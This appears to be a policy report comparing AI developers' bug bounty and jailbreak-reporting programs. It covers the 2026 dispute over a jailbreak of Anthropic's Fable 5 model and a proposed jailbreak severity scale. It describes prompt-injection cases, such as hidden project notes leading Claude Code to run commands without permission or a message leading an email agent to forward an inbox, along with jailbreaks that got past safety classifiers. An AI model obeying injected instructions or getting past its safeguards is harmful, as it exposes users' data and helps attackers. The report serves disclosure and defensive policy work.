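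Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws in other organizations' services. If a flaw in Claude also affected ChatGPT, a researcher in Anthropic's public program could tell OpenAI about the ChatGPT flaw at once. OpenAI's published confidentiality terms for its biology bounties contain no such promise.

The safe harbor protects researchers who follow the rules, report without making threats and act in good faith. Anthropic says it will not take legal action against them, but it reserves the "sole determination" of whether they acted in good faith. HackerOne advises against giving a company that power. HackerOne's record for the older disclosure program listed the program as covered by the platform's standard safe harbor. In the May record for the bounty, the entries for that safe harbor and the newer AI research safe harbor are both blank. The blanks may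 only mean that Anthropic had not yet completed the form.

#### Is a hijacked agent in scope?

Anthropic's rules do not mention prompt injection, but they cover at least some of the harm it can cause. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass the permission request.

An attacker might hide an instruction in the notes of a software project that a programmer then asks Claude Code to summarize. If Claude Code follows the instruction and runs a command without asking the programmer, the attack has defeated a software control and appears to be in scope. A reward is much less likely if Claude Code asks first and the programmer approves the command without reading it, because the control has worked as designed.

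An agent can also do harm while acting within its permissions. For example, a user might authorize an agent to read and send email, and a stranger's message might then cause it to forward the whole inbox. The failure would lie in the model's response to the message. Anthropic excludes "issues related to model content and responses", which could cover this case, but its examples are jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, none of which resembles a stolen inbox. Anthropic's older program also excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", a phrase the new rules omit. Anthropic may therefore have meant to leave more room for such reports, but unlike Google and OpenAI, it has not clearly put them in scope.

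Even the clearest case was unlikely to earn much in May 2026, because Anthropic was already working on a broad fix for the permission bypasses. It warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if they described problems that the fix would cover. If users let Claude Code edit files without approval and another program then runs an edited file, Anthropic holds the users responsible and does not count the result as a vulnerability.

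### OpenAI's higher security rewards

In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty, but the increase did not cover jailbreaks. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or Codex, can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. With bonuses, an exceptional flaw can earn nearly $172,000, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*.

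The base reward for exceptional flaws stayed at $100,000. OpenAI had raised it from $20,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. The new maximum comes from bonuses for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty bonus. OpenAI also planned short campaigns with extra money for people who test new features. It applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward and promised to make up the difference for rewards from the previous 30 days.

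Alongside the increase, OpenAI announced its next security sprint, a period of concentrated testing of its own systems, but did not give a start date. Researchers from Cathedral Systems, a security company, will work with OpenAI staff and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. A quarter of OpenAI's product engineers took part in the previous sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

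### What the gap in rewards shows

OpenAI's maximum reward for a security flaw is now about three and a half times the $50,000 it offers for a universal biology jailbreak. This difference is not evidence that OpenAI worries more about its servers than about biological weapons.

Few researchers are likely to earn the $172,000, which requires an exceptional flaw and the largest bonuses. An ordinary critical flaw, which earns $30,000, is a better comparison. If bonuses could raise that reward by the same proportion, it would be about $51,600, almost the same as the biology reward. The direction of change is also ambiguous, since OpenAI doubled the biology reward in July and the maximum for an exceptional security flaw rose by 72% in November.

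Maximum rewards are also a poor guide to ordinary payments. A few days after the safety program opened, Quinn found that it had paid an average of $500 for two reports. The security bounty had paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months, although its $100,000 maximum was more than 13 times the safety program's. Two payments are too few to establish what the safety program normally pays, but the security average shows that researchers rarely get close to $100,000.

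A bounty also has to attract people who could spend their time on something else. A researcher who can break into a large company's servers can choose from many other bounties, and criminals might pay for the same flaw. OpenAI may therefore have to offer more for a server flaw than for a biology jailbreak, even if it considers them equally dangerous. It also spends money on both problems outside its bounties, including on the jailbreak testing it arranges before a release.

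The $7,500 ceiling for hijacked agents is more informative, because a critical software flaw in ChatGPT can earn four times as much before bonuses, though both kinds of attack can expose a user's private data. OpenAI does not appear to have raised the safety ceiling in November. Unless it moves the most serious hijackings to the security bounty, it is offering much less for a successful attack through the model than for a similar one through the software. Google's rewards for the two kinds of attack are much closer.

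### Three ways to exclude a jailbreak

All three companies exclude jailbreaks from their public programs, but they give researchers different alternatives.

| Public program | What the rules say about jailbreaks | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | They "are out of scope for this program" | Apply to a private campaign, which may pay |
| Anthropic's security bounty | Issues with model content, including jailbreaks, are "out of scope" | Email the details to Anthropic, with no promise of payment |
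| Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program | They are "content-related issues", which do not qualify | Use the feedback tools inside the product |

OpenAI's exclusion is the least absolute, because it makes case-by-case exceptions for fixable flaws that lead directly to user harm. OpenAI considers a jailbreak trivial if, for example, it only produces information that is easy to find with a search engine. A jailbreak that produced new and dangerous information would not be trivial in that sense. But the general exclusion would still apply, and the harm would probably fall on people other than the user, so a researcher would be unwise to count on a reward.

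Anthropic's route is simpler for someone who already has a jailbreak. Anyone can email Anthropic the details needed to reproduce the problem, without first applying to a program. Anthropic does not promise payment in its public rules for these reports, even though the email address begins with "modelbugbounty". It pays for jailbreaks through separate programs, including one for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's policy also does not clearly protect the testing needed to find a jailbreak to report by email. Its safe harbor covers people who look for vulnerabilities in accordance with the bounty's rules, and those rules put jailbreaks out of scope. Still, it would be strange for Anthropic to sue someone who sent it a jailbreak, because it invites people to send them.

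## The Fable 5 dispute and Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's newest public model led the US government to restrict who could use it, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak before the launch. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the new finding was, and the industry had no common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. When the model returned, Anthropic proposed such a scale and opened a HackerOne program where anyone can report a cyber jailbreak, which gets a model to help with hacking.

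### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, so its safety classifiers had to stop the public from using the most dangerous of these abilities.

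Many hacking skills are "dual use", meaning that they help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic therefore trained the classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to users it trusts |
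| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing malware | Allow |

Bug bounty work is on the high-risk list, so Fable 5 should refuse to help a researcher look for flaws in another company's software. Anthropic also blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls these the safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers blocked requests instead.

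Value the Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports that outside bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours on the model before its launch. Anthropic also tested it against more than 30 known vulnerabilities, which were presumably established jailbreak techniques. Neither effort produced a universal jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute got further, developing a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extending it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives this account and cites Anthropic's report on the model. CNAS does not call the jailbreak universal, and Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5. The institute's method may therefore have worked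 on only a limited range of requests.

### A public claim, a private report and an export order

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny also published screenshots and the model's alleged system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation.

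Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Pliny had gotten past the model's own refusals, but the classifiers work separately from the model and were still running. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content. The system prompt mattered little, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

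Part of this rebuttal depends on a narrow definition of a jailbreak. Elsewhere Anthropic defines one as a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including its trained refusals. By that definition, Pliny did jailbreak Fable 5, at least for the outputs that really came from it. Anthropic's stronger point is that the results were of little use to an attacker.

The US government acted on a different report, by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the problem with US officials. Anthropic's relations with the government were already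 poor because the Pentagon had recently named the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

On June 12, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. CNAS describes this as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

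On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, reviewed the safeguards before the department withdrew the controls. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

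### How serious was the Amazon finding?

Anthropic's main argument is that attackers could have gotten the same results from other models. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

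Anthropic distinguishes three grades of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one produces a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviors. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, sided with Anthropic. She said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents.

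Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement is some evidence of the safeguards' strength, because CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls. But the public knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic, and that opinion concerns the safeguards as a whole, which could be strong overall and still have a serious weakness.

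One can also reasonably argue that the finding mattered. According to CNAS, officials had heard that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5, and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic complained that it had seen only "verbal evidence". On June 26, CNAS still considered the severity of the jailbreak unresolved.

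The officials also had to consider that the same technique might bypass more of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a further bypass could have given the public some of the strongest hacking abilities available. Amazon had also obtained exploit code, and Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it says it blocks. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the whole finding as routine defensive work.

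*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. There is no sign that Trim used the Amazon technique, but the case suggests that cyber jailbreaks interest criminals as well as researchers.

Anthropic has the stronger case on the finding itself. Its claim that weaker models could do the same is specific enough for others to check, and neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published evidence against it. However, Anthropic did not explain how it ran the comparison, which matters because a model can spot a flaw much more easily once somebody has pointed it to the right piece of code. The comparison suggests that shutting out every foreign national was excessive. It does not show that the officials were unreasonable to worry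 on June 12, because Anthropic published it only on June 30.

### What the clean bounty result established

The Amazon finding was consistent with the bounty result. Participants had been looking for universal jailbreaks, and nobody claims that Amazon found one. If participants had discovered 50 techniques that each got Fable 5 to perform a single forbidden task, Anthropic could still have truthfully announced that they had found no universal jailbreak. The result therefore gave almost no information about how many narrow jailbreaks existed, and Anthropic itself expected people to find many minor ones and some harmful ones.

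Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks makes more sense for biological and chemical weapons, where a novice needs reliable help with many steps, than for cyberattacks. An attacker with some skill may need a model's help with only one step. If a narrow jailbreak gets the model to find a single unknown flaw in software that millions of companies use, the attacker may be able to do the rest without the model.

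The evidence about universal jailbreaks was also limited. If participants found them at a constant average rate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about three per 1,000 hours, or one every 330 hours. The bounty result is therefore consistent with 1,000 equally skilled people finding three universal jailbreaks if each spent one hour on the public model.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had faced more than 1,000 hours of testing. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the 2024 prototype, and testers had spent about 1,700 hours on the classifiers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by January 2026. These totals are only roughly comparable, because an hour of testing by an expert may be worth many hours by beginners.

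Fable 5 did well in later independent testing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports estimates by FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs, of what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, but Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. FAR.AI published these results on July 29, so it probably tested Fable 5 with the new classifier in place.

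However, a model that resists jailbreaks in one test can still be jailbroken in another. Five days after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's proposed remedy was a common scale, which would help developers decide what to fix first and governments decide when to intervene. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has four measures:

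| Measure | What it covers | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single flaw | Many kinds of attack |
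| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The reviewer adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were three times as serious, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

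Capability gain matters more than the other measures because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Without this rule, a public prompt that works every time on dozens of topics but produces only textbook information could get a high total, because it would score well on breadth, ease and discoverability. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a demonstration of a common attack on website databases, taken from ordinary tutorials, rates CJS-0.

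Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, an attacker needs expertise to identify those three, so the score is lower.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced something severe enough to require a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. Or it may be much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed problems. The first reason applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable, so a jailbreak need not be universal to be rated serious.

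The rule helps less than it appears to with the complaint that developers play down jailbreaks of their own models. The developer still assigns the four scores, and a zero for capability gain is enough to make the result informational. A developer who wanted a low rating could get it through these scores, without lowering the final level. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but would like an independent expert to hear appeals. They suggest requiring a company's senior leaders to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and including such decisions in the company's published statistics.

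### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would score high on capability gain. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, but a reviewer could still raise the final level because of what the model found.

Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, so the calculation would stop at CJS-0. The rule against lowering a level does not prevent this, because it limits only a reviewer's discretion over a single calculation, and Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of each assessment.

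If Anthropic's tests were right, the same reasoning would make the Amazon finding informational too, because other models could find the same flaws and write the same code, and Fable 5 gave an attacker nothing new. The scale would not have ended the dispute on June 12, because the two sides would then have argued about the capability gain, but they would have known what to test.

A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix, since blocking an answer does little good if five other models will give it. But it can hide a growing danger. If every leading model becomes able to help with a certain attack and people can jailbreak all of them, each new jailbreak rates zero because it adds nothing to what attackers can already do, even though the attack has become easier for everyone.

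The draft also leaves open whether the baseline includes what other companies' models can do after a jailbreak, or only what they do normally. The difference is large if an attacker can jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. If the baseline includes jailbroken models, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would look less serious whenever a competitor had weak safeguards.

A technique scores zero on discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it secret and gets the full score if the researcher posts it online. This is accurate because publication increases the danger, but it also means that a researcher who thinks Anthropic has underrated a report could raise the rating by publishing it.

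Four days before Anthropic announced its proposal, CNAS recommended rating jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of these resemble Anthropic's measures. The exception is depth, which distinguishes jailbreaks that work for one exchange from those that last through a long conversation or a lengthy task by an agent. This distinction is useful for cyberattacks because they often take many steps. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to set up a process for reproducing and assessing reported jailbreaks, so that the government does not depend on the developer's rating.

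0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another scale, which scores a jailbreak higher if it works on many companies' models. Anthropic's measure of breadth counts targets and types of attack, not the number of models affected. Breaking ten companies' models would therefore not raise a technique's rating on Anthropic's scale, although such a technique would be much harder to contain.

### The HackerOne program

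Anthropic opened the cyber jailbreak program on HackerOne when Fable 5 returned in July 2026. It is much more open than the company's invitation-only bounty for CBRN jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe:

| | CBRN jailbreak bounty | Cyber jailbreak program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Accepted participants | Anyone |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Required | Not required |
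| Publication | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix | Allowed, once the researcher and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
| Telling other developers | Not clearly allowed | Explicitly allowed |

The program pays nothing, so it is not a bounty. Anthropic presumably paid for the private testing before the launch, but it doesn't pay outsiders who find a cyber jailbreak in the released model. People who come across a jailbreak by accident or want public credit for it will probably still report it, but the program gives researchers little incentive to make the long, deliberate searches that Anthropic's paid participants have made. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has warned that a researcher without a well-paid legitimate channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

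Anthropic may have had practical reasons not to pay. An open program with cash rewards would attract huge numbers of trivial reports, and the draft severity scale was too new to base payments on reliably. Anthropic also expected people to find many minor jailbreaks, and even small payments for each could become expensive.

The program lets researchers share their findings with other developers, so someone who jailbreaks Fable 5 can warn OpenAI or Google the same day. Under the CBRN bounty's terms, the researcher might need Anthropic's permission first, even though a weakness shared by several companies' models could be more dangerous there.

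Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programs to outside pressure. After the export controls, Anthropic badly needed to show the government that it had a credible way to learn about cyber jailbreaks. The timing fits, since Anthropic announced the program and the end of the controls in the same post. In that post it also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the new safeguards independently, and create a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The subject may also have played a part. Openness about cyber jailbreaks carries less risk because a company can patch a software flaw that a jailbreak has revealed, while there is no similar fix once instructions for making a weapon are out.

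### What has happened since July

Anthropic announced the program for Fable 5 and does not appear to have publicly extended it to later models. It also does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, how they were rated or how long the fixes took. Researchers may publish their own findings, but none of the cyber jailbreaks made public so far clearly came from the program.

A complaint from outside the program raises doubts about how Anthropic handles reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays the account of a researcher who, with colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, described seven jailbreaks in July. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both reports as "resolved". The researcher says that the same prompts for one of them still worked months later, and that Anthropic did not answer emails about it. The article gives only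 one side of the story, and the examples concerned drugs and weapons, not hacking. But if the account is accurate, a "resolved" label does not prove that Anthropic has fixed a jailbreak. Publishing the date and result of a retest would help outsiders judge whether a fix worked.

The CJS scale has influenced other companies more than the program has. Anthropic named Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose report had started the dispute, among the partners helping to draft it. Quartz described the project as an industry-wide rubric, but none of the three appears to have announced that it rates jailbreaks on the scale, and Google's bounty still does not pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic named and does not appear to have adopted the scale.

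The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four measures. The resemblance suggests that Anthropic's draft, or the discussions behind it, shaped the forum's proposal. The forum's proposal has a better chance of becoming a shared standard than one from a single company, because competing developers already belong to the forum.

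The forum had earlier arranged an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to disclose how much they use it. A common rating would make this sharing more useful, because a developer warned that a technique rates CJS-4 would know how quickly to test its own models.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It could maintain a common severity scale, but it would not satisfy critics who want someone other than the developers to grade the reports.

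## Why some developers adopted jailbreak bounties and others did not

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI pay outsiders who report security flaws, but only Amazon among them has clearly offered money for getting a model to help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for similar findings, while Google does not. Most of the seven companies made the same public promises about outside testing, so the promises alone cannot explain their different choices.

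### What Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI pay for

| Company | Start of AI coverage | Top reward | Who may enter | Treatment of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | November 2025, for the private program | $25,000 | Invited researchers and university teams | Pays for jailbreaks with a "security impact" and for help with CBRN weapons |
| Microsoft | October 12, 2023 | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Anyone who meets the general terms | Excludes content problems and prompt injections that affect only the attacker |
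| Meta | 2023 | No stated maximum for model flaws | Anyone who meets the general terms | Pays only for privacy and security flaws in its language models |
| xAI | Not stated | $20,000 | Anyone | Sends them to a safety email address |

Amazon opened its private program with a live event in Austin. The program covers Amazon's Nova models and some of its other AI applications. Amazon brought together professional security researchers and teams from its university competition, the Nova AI Challenge, and planned to invite more people in early 2026.

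Participants in Amazon's bounty program may look for ways a model might "unintentionally assist with harmful activities", including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events. Someone who got Nova to explain how to make a nerve agent could therefore ask for a reward even though the answer exposed no customer data. Amazon thus also has a jailbreak bounty, which came about 15 months after Anthropic announced its own.

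Amazon did not announce a fixed set of questions or a test for a universal jailbreak, and it did not define "security impact". Its staff presumably judge the danger of each answer separately, so they can reward a narrow jailbreak that produces a single dangerous recipe. Under OpenAI's rules, the same jailbreak would earn a partial award at best. But Amazon learns less if nobody wins its top reward, because its reviewers may simply have set a high bar. In the same situation, OpenAI would at least know that no participant had reported a prompt that passed its test questions.

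Amazon's private bounty program is invitation-only, but other researchers can report security flaws in its AI applications through the public program. When the private program began, the public one had paid over $55,000 for more than 30 AI findings, or roughly $1,800 each.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* began as a bounty for the Bing search engine's AI features and now covers the Copilot assistant. The rules do not use the word "jailbreak", but two exclusions cover most jailbreaks. Microsoft normally pays nothing for "content-related issues" or for prompt injections with no security impact beyond the attacker. People can still report bad content through the same portal, under the heading "AI derived harm", and Microsoft considers every report case by case.

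Microsoft also pays much more for conventional flaws than for flaws specific to AI. A critical code injection can earn $30,000, while "inference manipulation", which presumably includes prompt injection, earns at most $8,000. That is close to the $7,500 maximum in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and well below the $20,000 Google pays for a hijacked assistant.

Meta added its generative AI features to an existing bug bounty in 2023, according to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). In 2024 it gave more detail about language models. Meta wants reports that demonstrate "integral privacy or security issues", such as a way to extract training data, and pays at least $500 for any report it rewards. It also offers invited researchers up to $300,000 for breaking Private Processing, a protected computing environment for WhatsApp data, but that reward doesn't concern what a model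 will say.

xAI pays $10,000 to $20,000 for a critical flaw through HackerOne, under a security policy with an expiry date of June 7, 2026. The policy directs both jailbreaks and prompt injections to the company's AI safety team by email, with no promise of payment. xAI therefore drew the line in an unusual place. At Google, a stranger's calendar invitation that hijacks a victim's assistant is among the most valuable findings, but xAI classes prompt injection with jailbreaks as a "model safety" issue.

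### Did anyone copy Anthropic?

Microsoft, Google and Meta extended their bounties to AI in 2023, before Anthropic announced its jailbreak bounty in August 2024, so they cannot have taken their original AI rules from it. Only OpenAI and Amazon began paying for reports of dangerous answers after that announcement.

The evidence of imitation is strongest for OpenAI, whose first round closely resembled Anthropic's. Both had ten questions and a top reward of $25,000. OpenAI could have copied the format from public information, because Anthropic had published a detailed account of its 2024 round, including the grading and the results, about half a year before OpenAI's announcement.

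The matching $25,000 rewards at Anthropic and OpenAI are weak evidence that one company followed the other. Companies seem to settle on round numbers in this range for very different work. Amazon also chose $25,000, while Microsoft's maximum for Copilot is $30,000 and xAI's for a critical flaw is $20,000. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rewards also didn't match for long. Anthropic started at $15,000 and later went to $35,000, while OpenAI went to $50,000.

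OpenAI credited nobody for the design when it announced its first round, and Amazon did not mention Anthropic either. These omissions are weak evidence about whether Anthropic influenced either program, because a company has little reason to credit a competitor while launching its own. An account from the people who designed OpenAI's test would be better evidence.

The two companies could also have arrived at similar tests by consulting the same experts. Before activating its stronger safeguards in May 2025, Anthropic consulted specialists from SecureBio, Deloitte and elsewhere, partly at a meeting organized by the Frontier Model Forum. The specialists said that a model would do the most harm by helping repeatedly over a long process. A company that accepts this analysis will want to know whether one jailbreak works on many questions.

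OpenAI belongs to the same forum and has also worked with SecureBio. The tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra came after the first biology bounty, so they are not evidence that SecureBio passed the idea between the companies, but they do show how few specialists there are. Some participants may well have worked on both companies' bounties, since OpenAI invited established biology red-teamers and Anthropic recruited people with jailbreak experience. That overlap would show only that OpenAI could have heard about Anthropic's methods from participants, and it could already read about them.

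Sharing a contractor does not explain which developers adopted jailbreak bounties. HackerOne hosts both Anthropic's jailbreak bounty and xAI's security bounty, yet xAI directs jailbreak reports to an email address. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd for its public bounties.

The evidence that Amazon imitated Anthropic is weaker, even though Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and could easily have studied Anthropic's approach. Amazon used neither the fixed questions nor the universal test, the most distinctive parts of Anthropic's design. CyberScoop's *Amazon rolls out AI bug bounty program* called Amazon the latest company to open its language models to outside security researchers. By then Amazon could have followed many other programs, including Google's AI program, which had launched a month earlier.

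Anthropic based its jailbreak bounty on existing software security practice, describing it in its May 2025 safety report as following "best practices for securing high-value software". OpenAI had run a software bounty since 2023 and could have made the same connection. Anthropic's example probably influenced OpenAI's choice in part, since OpenAI's staff almost certainly knew about a rival's well-publicized program, but the public evidence does not prove it.

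### Shared promises

Anthropic gave a different explanation in August 2024, writing that its bounty "aligns with commitments we've signed onto with other AI companies". It named the White House commitments of July 2023 and a G7 code of conduct.

The White House text let companies choose between offering bounties for "unsafe behaviors" and adding AI to their existing bounties. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published in October 2023, is weaker. Organizations are only "encouraged to consider" helping outsiders report problems, for example through bounties, contests or prizes. The code refers to "weaknesses" without specifying that they include unsafe behavior.

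A company can easily satisfy that wording with a conventional bounty. The OECD publishes companies' reports on how they apply the G7 code. Amazon cites bug bounty programs in its report as part of its investment in "external security research".

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more demanding. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, mention bounties in two places, for two purposes:

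| Part of the code | Purpose | Role of bounties |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Learning about a model's abilities and effects | One of 11 example methods that companies must take into account |
| Security assurance | Protecting the company's models from theft and unauthorized access | Public testing of internet-facing systems, "as appropriate" |

A jailbreak bounty serves the monitoring purpose, but so do several other methods on the list, including user feedback, incident forms and watching public forums. So Google's feedback tools are a legitimate choice under the code. The security passage describes a bounty much like the ones Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already ran, but companies may depart from that passage if they protect their models equally well another way.

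Elsewhere, the code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking as an example, and requires companies to test how well they work. It does not require a bounty, so a company can do this testing with its own staff, hired red-teamers or a government institute.

A secret bounty would also not satisfy every part of the code. To support monitoring after release, companies promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. They normally may not delay an evaluator's publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's published NDA terms have no such limit. The code allows longer delays when publication would materially increase the danger. This exception would probably cover a working biology jailbreak, but perhaps not a summary of how many people had tried to find one.

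The record of signatures shows how little the promises determined:

| Company | White House commitments, July 2023 | Safety chapter of the EU code | Pays for some dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | No |

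The entries for the EU code come from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Five companies signed both texts. All three companies that pay people for getting dangerous answers from their models are among them, so the commitments may have encouraged them to do so, but the other two signatories, Google and Microsoft, do not pay for such answers.

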